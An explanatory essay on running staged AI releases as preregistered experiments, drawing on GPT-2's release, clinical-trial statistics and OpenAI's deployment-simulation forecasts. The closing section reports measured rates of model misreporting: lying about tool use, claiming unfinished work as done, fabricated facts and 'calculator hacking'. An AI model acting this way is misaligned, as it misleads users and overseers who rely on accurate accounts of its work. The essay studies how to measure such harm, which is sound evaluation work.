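# Designing staged AI deployments as experiments with hypotheses declared in advance

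## What a staged release is and what would make it an experiment

A staged release gives people access to an AI system in steps, each of which reaches more people or lets the system do more. A developer might open a new language model first to its own staff, then to a few partner companies, then to everyone. Or it might keep the same audience and add functions, starting with text and later letting the system browse the web or send email. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, describes the time between stages as time for the developer to watch for malicious users and research possible harms.

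Developers stage releases to limit harm, since a fault can hurt only the people the system reaches, and to learn from real use before releasing more widely. These aims conflict. A release to twenty trusted partners limits harm very well, but the developer learns little from it about how strangers will use the system. The partners do not attack it, and a fault that appears once in 50,000 conversations will probably not turn up in their first thousand. The choice of early users matters too. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them, partly so that outside auditors need not fear losing access after an unflattering finding.

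### GPT-2

The first prominent case at a language-model laboratory was OpenAI's GPT-2. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, OpenAI declined to release the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam or abuse. It published a much smaller version, called the decision "an experiment" and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI moved from withholding the full model to a "staged release" only in May.

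OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's early posts gave 117, 345 and 762 million for the three smaller ones.) *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what the company did between releases. Staff monitored forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. They sorted possible misusers into low-skilled individuals, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. Four outside institutions also studied how credible readers found the models' text, how extremists might use it, how well software could detect it and what biases it carried.

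In November OpenAI reported the results. Readers surveyed by Cornell University gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. The company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

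The nine months produced real knowledge, but OpenAI hadn't declared in advance which findings would count against release. In August it wrote that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In November it had a detector that was 95% accurate, called that too low for a detector working alone, and released the model, partly to help others study detection. That may well have been the right decision, but nobody had said beforehand whether a 95% detector should count for or against release. The credibility scores could also be read either way. In August, Cornell's finding that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, made OpenAI more cautious. In November, OpenAI took the small rise from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to publish.

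The evidence on misuse was the weakest. Staff could search only public discussion, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that the most skilled groups are hard to observe. Anyone could download the released versions, so nobody knew how much text people had generated with them. Finding no cases in an unknown amount of use does not set an upper limit on the rate of harm. OpenAI came closest to a commitment in August, when it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plans for the largest one. It did not say how much malicious use would do so. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its sequence of releases to give the field a full test case. Solaiman and colleagues saw an urgent need for "principled decision-making frameworks".

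### Iterative deployment

OpenAI later adopted learning from release as a principle. In a passage that Willison reproduced on his blog, co-founder Greg Brockman argued that "early and frequent contact with reality" helps developers catch errors in their predictions. He also suggested making the steps between releases smaller by deploying successive snapshots from a single training run.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest statement of what the company calls iterative deployment. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap, so it made sense to treat weak systems such as GPT-2 with "outsized caution". It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one,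 while society gets time to adapt. Iterative deployment covers a succession of different models, whereas a staged release widens access to a single system or, as with GPT-2, to one family of models.

Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, disputed this history. Nolan reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025) that Brundage said none of the caution over GPT-2 was based on expecting a leap, and that the release was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step. He worried more about the burden of proof, and argued that a developer that needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it acts on a concern will "just keep shipping" when it lacks that evidence.

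Brundage's worry is about what happens by default when a stage ends without clear evidence either way. Many stages will end like this, because rare harms seldom show up in small samples. Iterative deployment as a doctrine has no rule for whether the release should then advance or wait.

### From a gradual release to a test

An experiment specifies in advance which results would count against its hypothesis. A company about to launch an AI agent that manages people's email might instead plan only to "release gradually and monitor." No outcome could contradict that plan. If users report twelve wrongly deleted messages in the first month, the company can call twelve a small number or a large one, depending on how much it wants to proceed.

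A testable version of the same plan needs a claim that could fail, a defined measure, a planned amount of use, something to compare with, and a rule that ties results to decisions. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety hypothesis | A statement about harm that the data from a stage could show to be false | The agent takes an unauthorized action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 task sessions |
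| Endpoint | The outcome a stage measures, with a fixed rule for counting it | A session in which the agent deletes or sends something that the user neither requested nor confirmed, on the verdict of two reviewers |
| Exposure | The amount of use in a stage, in a stated unit | 60,000 task sessions with the new agent |
| Comparison | The same measure without the new system | 60,000 sessions with the current agent, after random assignment of users |
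| Success criterion | The result, fixed in advance, that permits the next stage | At most one such session among the 60,000 |
| Stopping rule | The result, fixed in advance, that halts or reverses a stage | A fourth such session, at any time, returns every user to the current agent |

A stage gate is the decision point between two stages, where the company advances the release, holds it or moves it back. Here, the company advances the release if it has counted no more than one bad session by the end of the stage. If it has counted two or three, it holds the release while it looks for the cause.

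Only one bad session is allowed in 60,000, even though a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean six, because a stage is only a sample. If the sessions are independent, one bad session in 60,000 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.8 in 10,000, which is under the limit. Two bad sessions are compatible with a rate slightly above 1 in 10,000, so they leave open the possibility that the hypothesis is false.

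The comparison group is useful when results are bad because it helps identify the cause. Four events with the new agent and none with the old one suggest that the new model is the cause, while four with each suggest a problem with the tasks or with how reviewers count events.

Preregistration means filing the hypotheses, measures and analysis in a dated record before anyone sees the outcomes. It can be done one stage at a time. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a study of when to cut off and restart an AI coding agent, used a series of small experiments on 19 programming problems. The first stage compared different cutoffs over 70 attempts, and the second tested the selected cutoff on new tasks over 60 attempts. Each stage built on the one before, but the researchers set its task rule, intervention, outcome measure and stopping rule before observing new results. They acknowledge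 that this is not equivalent to a single preregistered study. It does prevent anyone from changing a test after seeing its results. A staged release could follow the same pattern by allowing revisions only at each gate.

Existing rules cover part of this. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most capable models, signatories define measurable tiers of risk and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. However, these tiers are based mainly on a model's capabilities rather than on how often harm occurs in use. The chapter also lists staged access as a safety measure, including "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring", but doesn't specify what the monitoring would have to show. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists making developers apply comparable criteria for acceptable risk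 as an unsolved problem.

### How much staging is worth

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI companies, is sceptical of staged release. The forum post *Staged release* observes that the term has grown vague since GPT-2, when it meant publishing a weaker model before a stronger one. For models available only through a company's servers, it may now mean starting with a weaker version, fewer users or fewer functions. If a new model is only slightly better than those already available, there is little need to release it in stages.

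On this argument, staging matters most where risk assessment and misuse prevention are weak, and a laboratory that did both well would hardly need it. Its tests would bring out any dangerous capability before release, with a safety margin to cover the tests' errors. The model would resist manipulation, and the company would watch for misuse in users' prompts and in the data they supply for fine-tuning (further training on their own examples). Stein-Perlman's impression was that no laboratory yet did all of this very well, and that staging would matter more once modest advances could enable catastrophic misuse. Stein-Perlman ends the post by tentatively asking laboratories to offer frontier models at first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), or else to keep untrusted users few enough to monitor closely.

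This argument holds up well for outsiders misusing a closed model, but its assumption of small steps now looks dated. According to *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, limited early access to Anthropic's model Mythos revealed a measurable jump in cybersecurity capability. Misuse is also not the only danger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing a model after limited staff use exposed unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations had missed. A laboratory also has trouble knowing whether it meets Stein-Perlman's condition. It learns how good its pre-release tests are by comparing them with what happens in use, and a small first stage lets it make that comparison while few people are using the model.

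Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. Combined with Stein-Perlman's point, this raises a problem, because experience with the last model is most informative about the next when the two are nearly alike, which is also when caution matters least. After a large jump, the old evidence is a poor guide to the new model, and the developer has to gather new evidence at each stage of the release.

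Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, objects that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Writing hypotheses and stopping rules in advance partly answers this objection, because it limits the harm a stage can do before it ends and lets outsiders check whether anyone learned from it. But third parties, such as people who receive an agent's emails, have still not consented. And if even one occurrence of a harm would be intolerable, no stage of real use is small enough to serve as a test.

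### Why published weights leave nothing to withdraw

A stopping rule relies on the developer being able to withdraw the system. A developer that has published a model's weights (the file of trained parameters) cannot do this, because anyone can copy the file and run the model on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no method exists for rolling back all the copies, and that the developer cannot guarantee that users will adopt a later fix. OpenAI published weights at every stage of the GPT-2 release, so it could delay the next size but could not recall the ones it had already released.

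A developer that publishes a model's weights loses more than the ability to roll back the release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers can no longer observe how people use a published model, and that a small number of harmful training examples can undo its safety training. The developer therefore cannot measure exposure or count endpoints, and many of the systems in use may no longer be the one it tested.

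Any experiment therefore has to come before the weights are published. Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted access for models of intermediate risk. They cite GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.AI opened broader access through its servers, and it released the weights after the safety evaluations were complete.

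Offering a hosted service before releasing the weights works only while the weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first, intending to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked after 12 days. From then on, the company could no longer use what it learned from the hosted stage to decide whether to publish them.

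## Writing the safety hypotheses and success criteria before release

A developer can hold each stage of a release to a written standard as long as it can still withdraw the system. To turn "the email agent is safe enough for more users" into a hypothesis, the team has to choose a harm, a unit of exposure, a counting rule, a grader, a threshold and a comparison, and then decide how it will respond to each possible result. The order matters because the team can't set a maximum rate until it knows what counts as an event and what to divide by.

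### From "safe enough" to a testable claim

Each hypothesis should cover a single harm. "Unsafe behaviour" includes both a deleted contract and a rude reply, so a fall in rude replies could hide a rise in deleted contracts. Averaging across models can also hide opposite changes. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six language models on four sets of safety questions, directly and inside three kinds of scaffold. One scaffold split each question into parts and sent them to the model separately. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average change was 0.4 points. Gringras concludes that developers should not base deployment decisions on a single composite safety score.

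The unit of exposure should match how the harm occurs. Suppose the current email agent takes 20 actions in a typical session and the new one takes 40. If each action is equally likely to go wrong, the new agent's error rate per session roughly doubles, while its error rate per action stays the same. Both figures are correct, but a team that chooses between them after the stage will be tempted to use the per-action rate. The session is probably the better unit here, because users hand over a whole task and are affected by any error in it.

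The system also has to stay the same while the team counts bad sessions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists model updates during a study among the threats to a valid result, and recommends keeping the same version throughout. If engineers patch the agent halfway through 60,000 sessions, the team has only 30,000 sessions with each version. A single bad session with the patched agent would then prevent the team from showing that its rate of bad sessions is below 1 in 10,000.

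Most arguments will be over the counting rule. The agent might archive a message instead of deleting it, delete 200 at once, or act on a loose instruction such as "clean up my inbox". The team has to decide beforehand which of these count as events, whether 200 deletions are one event or 200, and how to treat sessions that crash. Small changes in measurement can change results substantially. When Gringras gave models the same questions in open-ended instead of multiple-choice form, and scored them accordingly, measured safety rose by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on the sycophancy questions. Scoring refusals with a keyword search instead of a language model would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

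In practice, a language model will apply the rule to all 60,000 sessions and flag suspicious ones for human reviewers. If this grader wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent sessions, it will produce about 60 false alarms, compared with 6 real events at a rate of 1 in 10,000, so people must check every flag. Missed events are more dangerous because nobody reviews the sessions the grader doesn't flag. One confirmed event in 60,000 sessions gives an upper confidence bound of 0.79 in 10,000, but only if the grader catches every bad session. If it catches 70% of them, the bound rises to about 1.13 in 10,000 and the agent fails. The team therefore needs a grader that catches at least 80%, and it can test this before the release by planting known bad sessions among ordinary ones.

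The developer should check its grader on the specific harm being tested, because a grader can be good at one task and poor at another. Gringras had a second model rescore a sample of answers, and the two sets of scores matched on 90% of them. But on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.95 for factual questions and only 0.49 for whether a model had refused the right requests.

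The threshold is a value judgment, though arithmetic can show what it commits the developer to. If the next stage will bring five million sessions a month, a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows up to 500 unauthorized deletions or messages every month. Someone with authority over the release should say whether 500 is acceptable before the stage begins, since it is much easier to find 500 acceptable once the product is popular. Put together, these choices turn "safe enough" into something like this:

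> In fewer than 1 in 10,000 task sessions, version 2.1 of the agent deletes or sends something that the user neither requested nor confirmed. The agent stays unchanged throughout the stage. A session counts once, however many messages it affects. Two reviewers who don't know which agent handled the session confirm each event. The screening model catches at least 80% of planted cases.

### Absolute limits and non-inferiority margins

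That hypothesis sets an absolute limit, which compares the system with a fixed number. Write *p* for the true share of sessions with an unauthorized action. The null hypothesis is the claim that the data have to overturn, and here it is that the agent is too dangerous:

Null hypothesis: *p* ≥ 1 in 10,000

Alternative hypothesis: *p* < 1 in 10,000

The success criterion of at most one bad session in 60,000 follows from a 5% cap on the risk of passing an agent whose rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. With six bad sessions expected, the probability of seeing one or none is e⁻⁶ × (1 + 6), or about 1.7%, while the probability of seeing two or fewer is about 6.2%. (This leaves aside events that the grader misses.)

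An absolute limit suits a new function with no track record, or a harm that users would not accept at today's rate either. Where an existing system already causes some of the harm and people put up with it, the developer can ask whether the new system is worse by more than a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) applies the idea to safety: researchers try to show that a new treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. With Δ (delta) for the margin, the hypotheses are:

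Null hypothesis: *p*(new) − *p*(old) ≥ Δ

Alternative hypothesis: *p*(new) − *p*(old) < Δ

In *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the same form for lost effectiveness and expects companies to specify the margin in advance. The new treatment passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the loss in effectiveness is below the margin.

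Suppose the current email agent misfiles a message in 2.0% of sessions, and the developer will tolerate an increase of less than 0.5 percentage points. The new agent misfiles a message in 2.2% of sessions. Whether the new agent passes depends on how many sessions the team has observed.

| Sessions with each agent | Misfilings, old and new | 95% interval for the increase, in points | Ordinary test for a difference | Non-inferior? |
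|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 and 110 | −0.36 to 0.76 | No significant difference | Not shown |
| 20,000 | 400 and 440 | −0.08 to 0.48 | No significant difference | Shown |
| 200,000 | 4,000 and 4,400 | 0.11 to 0.29 | Significantly worse | Shown |

With 5,000 sessions each, the data are compatible with an increase of 0.76 points, so the agent does not pass. With 200,000, the new agent is clearly worse, but by an amount the developer had said it would accept. Gringras reports a real result of this kind, in which a scaffold that lets the model reason and use tools in a loop lowered average measured safety by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant but well within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered.

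The European Medicines Agency explains that poor measurement makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false pass more likely in a non-inferiority test. Ordinary tests for a difference do not have this weakness. If the true misfiling rates were 2.0% and 2.8%, the new agent should fail. But a grader that missed half of all misfilings would record 1.0% and 1.4%, and with enough sessions the new agent would pass on that 0.4-point difference. Careless grading therefore helps the developer, which is another reason to set the grader's minimum accuracy in advance.

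Margins can also add up across releases. Five successive agents, each 0.4 points worse than the last, could all pass and together double the misfiling rate from 2.0% to 4.0%. A developer can prevent this by comparing every version with the same fixed baseline or by adding an absolute ceiling.

### What each result triggers

The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) once set a staged safety standard that shows how to tie decisions to results. It advised makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes to compare heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients on the new drug with those in a control group. An independent committee would judge each event without knowing which treatment the patient had received. The FDA then looked at the ratio of the two risks, particularly the upper end of its 95% confidence interval.

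If the upper end was 1.8 or more, meaning that the data could not rule out an 80% increase in risk, the company needed another large safety trial before applying for approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company would generally have to run another trial after launch to show that the upper end was below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, the company generally needed no further heart trial. The FDA also warned that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was under 1.8.

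The looser limit applied while few people took the drug, and the tighter one applied once many did. A staged AI release could use the same pattern, with one limit for opening the system to 10,000 users and a stricter one for opening it to everyone. The company would know at the start that a result between the two limits would allow only the smaller release. OpenAI had no such rule when its GPT-2 detector fell short of the company's own figure.

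### The burden of proof

All the null hypotheses above assume that the system is too harmful until the data show otherwise. An ordinary significance test instead assumes no difference, and a team can fail to find one simply by collecting too little data. In the first row of the table, a developer could truthfully report "no significant increase in errors" after 5,000 sessions, and could do so even more easily after 500. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional *p*-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it.

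Pesticide regulators have faced the same problem. Under the European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, field researchers start by assuming that a pesticide harms bees, because earlier, simpler tests have not ruled out the risk. *The use of statistical tools in field testing*, on genetically modified crops, gives a practical reason for assuming harm, which is that anyone who wants to demonstrate safety then has to run large, well-replicated experiments.

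The choice of null hypothesis determines what a developer does when a stage of an AI release ends without clear evidence. Miles Brundage worried that the developer would keep shipping in that case. If the null hypothesis is that the release is harmful, the developer pauses it until there is more data.

Holding to a standard declared in advance has drawbacks, as the diabetes rule shows. By 2020 companies had completed many heart trials under the 2008 standard. According to the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), none had found an increased risk of events caused by blocked blood flow, and some had found a reduced risk. The FDA withdrew the old standard and instead proposed minimum amounts of exposure to a drug, including 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials. The old standard may have been too burdensome, but nobody could have known this without the trials, which also taught doctors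 that some of the drugs protect the heart. The FDA relaxed its standard after the evidence had accumulated, and for all companies at once. A laboratory could similarly relax a limit for its next release, but it should not do so for the one in progress.

### Does declaring in advance change results?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onward. All of the later teams had registered their outcomes before publication, while none of the earlier teams had. Twelve of the later trials found a significant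 benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which their investigators might have presented as the main result if they had not declared a main outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several rival explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, at 60% before and 64% after, so a shift toward comparing new drugs with effective treatments, which is a harder test, is unlikely to explain the drop. Industry sponsorship was very common in the later trials, but it should have pushed results toward success. Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

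Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials on their list first received funding before 2000, the year the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them probably registered partway through. Registration could still have kept investigators from switching outcomes at publication, but in those trials it came after some data already existed.

Broader comparisons show a smaller effect or none. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared 165 trials across 32 meta-analyses. Trials not registered in advance tended to report larger benefits, but the result was also compatible with no difference. *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) found little evidence that registered trials reported fewer positive results. The fall from 17 in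 30 to 2 in 25 is therefore a poor guide to what registration alone would do elsewhere.

One reason may be that investigators often depart from what they registered. In outcome switching, they drop a declared main outcome, promote a secondary one, add a new one or change when to measure it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, checked 389 trials with a clear registered outcome and found that 130 had changed at least one. In about half of those, the publication omitted the registered outcome or no longer labelled it as the main one. Trials with a change reported effects 16% larger on average. The problem was worse during the pandemic. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found switches in 104 of 212 trials, and only 16 of the 104 reports justified them.

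So a filed plan does little unless someone compares it with the final report. AI developers would have the same freedom to switch outcomes. A drug company gains from searching many outcomes for a benefit, whereas a developer testing for harm hopes to find none, and can get that result by narrowing the definition of an event or moving awkward cases into another category.

### Preregistering a test of an AI system

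Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, though OpenAI has preregistered a forecast of harm rates. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI research venues do not require preregistration. They recommend adopting it, but acknowledge that researchers in other fields report more stress and longer projects when they preregister.

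Gringras's own study shows how many choices need to be fixed in advance. The registered plan listed 29 analytic choices, such as which models to include and how to treat unreadable answers. If each had only two options, there would be over 500 million ways to analyse the same data. Gringras ran a small fraction of them. The harm from the scaffold that splits up questions appeared in all 18 versions of the main analysis. The result for another scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticizes the first one's answer, depended much more on the choice of analysis. The main analysis showed a slight fall in safety, but about three quarters of 384 exploratory versions showed a significant improvement, so someone selling that scaffold could have picked a favourable analysis after seeing the results.

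Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrates the same problem with simulated experiments on anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates toward it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Vaccaro proposes a template for researchers who study the behaviour of AI agents. They record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, limits on computation and retries, the rules for excluding refused or garbled answers, and the model and prompt used for grading. They also name the main outcome and the decision rule, disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and on which models, and confirm that they have not begun collecting data.

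Some economists have argued that preregistration isn't worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes the problem worse, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report one. A developer can't give the same users their first month with an agent twice, but it can regrade the saved sessions as often as it likes for very little money. The grading prompt and the counting rule are therefore the most important things to fix in advance, and the disclosure of pilot work should cover every grader the team tried on earlier logs.

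A developer's ordinary evaluation reports won't fill this gap. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Its reporting framework has a place for preregistration and the protocol before a run, but its software leaves these commitments to separate registration systems because published reports seldom record them. Someone who reads only the report usually can't tell whether the developer chose its threshold before or after seeing the score. A release plan should state the threshold and the action on either side of it, as the FDA did for diabetes drugs, and the final report should print both next to the result.

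### Harms that nobody predicted

A serious objection to declaring hypotheses in advance is that the worst harms may be ones nobody thought to list. OpenAI, for example, discovered behaviour in its staff trial that its evaluations had missed. A team that closely watches three declared endpoints might overlook a fourth problem, or treat three good results as proof of general safety. Vaccaro considers a related worry, that compulsory preregistration would discourage unplanned discoveries, and answers that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the work as exploratory.

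For a release, this means combining confirmatory endpoints with open-ended surveillance. The endpoints test the declared hypotheses, and only their results can justify advancing to the next stage. Through surveillance, the developer looks for anything else by reviewing user complaints, reading random sessions and searching for odd patterns. This needs no hypothesis and can give grounds to stop a release, but it can't show that a harm is rare, because nobody was counting that harm from the start. An unexpected finding should be allowed to count against the system but never in its favour, because otherwise the developer could use a favourable one to offset a failed endpoint.

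The team can cover harms it hasn't foreseen by defining an endpoint by its consequences, whatever the cause, such as "any event that costs a user more than $1,000 or exposes private information to a stranger." It can also decide beforehand who reviews a surprising report and how quickly, how severe the reported event must be to pause the stage, and who may restart it.

Suppose reviewers notice that the email agent has revealed a user's medical appointment while declining an invitation. They search the saved sessions and find eleven similar cases. That count can help the team decide whether to pause, but it is a poor test because the team defined the failure after seeing the cases. The team would do better to fix the fault, declare a new endpoint with its own limit, and test it on fresh sessions in the next stage. If the harm is severe, the current stage should not pass, even if it meets the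 limits on its original endpoints.

Every such change belongs in a dated log that gives the original plan, the new one, the reason, and which results the team had already seen. The log in Gringras's study has nine entries, each comparing the registered method with the one used. Four entries record methods that ended up as planned. The others include a wrongly configured limit on answer length, an added model and a different statistical method. Gringras also found that questions registered as a test of flattery tested factual knowledge about AI instead. An addendum introduced questions that did test flattery, and the original ones stayed as a control. Readers can judge whether any of these changes helped the result, which they could not do for most of the pandemic trials that switched outcomes.

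## Forecasting harm rates before the first user

Once a team has a written limit for each harm, it can test the system against those limits before giving anyone access. Most pre-release tests are poorly suited to this because testers choose the prompts for their difficulty. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a ChatGPT model from March 2026, failed 16.9% of OpenAI's hard prompts about graphic violence, but in real use only about 14 in every 100,000 of its responses broke the same rule. Both figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI researchers tried to forecast harm rates in real use and then checked their forecasts against the actual rates.

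### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, has an unreleased model answer real past conversations. It has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
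3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix a grading prompt for each item. The share of responses that the grader flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations. They check whether their list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close each forecast came.

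The new model answers questions that people already asked the old one. Those people never see the new answers, so a bad answer about a tax return, for example, does no harm.

### The GPT-5.4 forecast

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, with personal identifiers removed. Roughly 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the earlier models GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last response in each conversation, using prompts that the researchers had fixed beforehand.

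A forecast is useful only if it beats methods that take less work, so the researchers compared theirs with two baselines. The first assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The second used OpenAI's hard-prompt tests, which cover nine of the categories. To convert test scores into real-world rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of the three earlier models. This was not a strong baseline, because three points are very few for fitting a line.

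The team preregistered three hypotheses:

- The simulation forecasts rates more accurately than the assumption of no change (H1, the primary hypothesis).
- It forecasts them more accurately than the hard-prompt tests (H2).
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic (H3).

For H1 and H2 they also fixed a scoring rule, the binomial negative log-likelihood. With *p* for the forecast rate, *N* for the number of real responses and *K* for the number the grader flagged, the score is:

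−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores badly if it gave the actual count a low probability. The researchers added half an event to each count before turning it into a forecast, because a forecast of exactly zero would get an infinitely bad score if the harm then occurred even once. They averaged the difference between the two methods' scores over all categories, then calculated how often an average at least that favourable would arise if the sign of each difference were random.

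The data did not support H1. The simulation scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely moved since GPT-5.2, which made "no change" a good guess.

The simulation beat the hard-prompt tests in six of nine categories, and its average advantage across all nine had a p-value of 0.047. Of the 512 possible combinations of signs for the nine differences, 24 gave an average at least as favourable as the real one, and two more would have raised the p-value above 0.05. Williams and colleagues write in an appendix that the result "should not be described as confirmatory", because they had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

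The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, contains earlier forecasts than those the study scored. OpenAI published the earlier forecasts for the last three rows only as a chart. The two sets may not be strictly comparable, since the card also gives a lower rate of disallowed sexual content for GPT-5.2 than the study does.

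| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast in the system card | Forecast amended on 20 April | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 47.1 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 46.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 20.1 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 22.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
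| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | – | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for helping with violent wrongdoing matched the real rate, and the simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Across the eleven kinds of disallowed content, eight of the amended forecasts were too low and two were too high, and underestimating harm is the worse error for a safety test.

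The scoring rule also lets common behaviours dominate the average, whatever their severity. The gap on fabricated facts counted about 230 times as much as the gap on sexual content involving minors. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average, but the team had registered all 20 categories. This weighting is another reason to give each severe harm its own criterion.

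The simulation looks best at predicting whether a rate will rise or fall. Over three launches, 13 of the rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the hard-prompt tests for 7 (54%). Three of the hard-prompt tests' six errors were on extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the tests predicted no change. When small changes are included, the simulation was right for 20 of 27 rates and the hard-prompt tests for 16. Developers most need to know about large changes, but before release nobody knows which rates will change that much.

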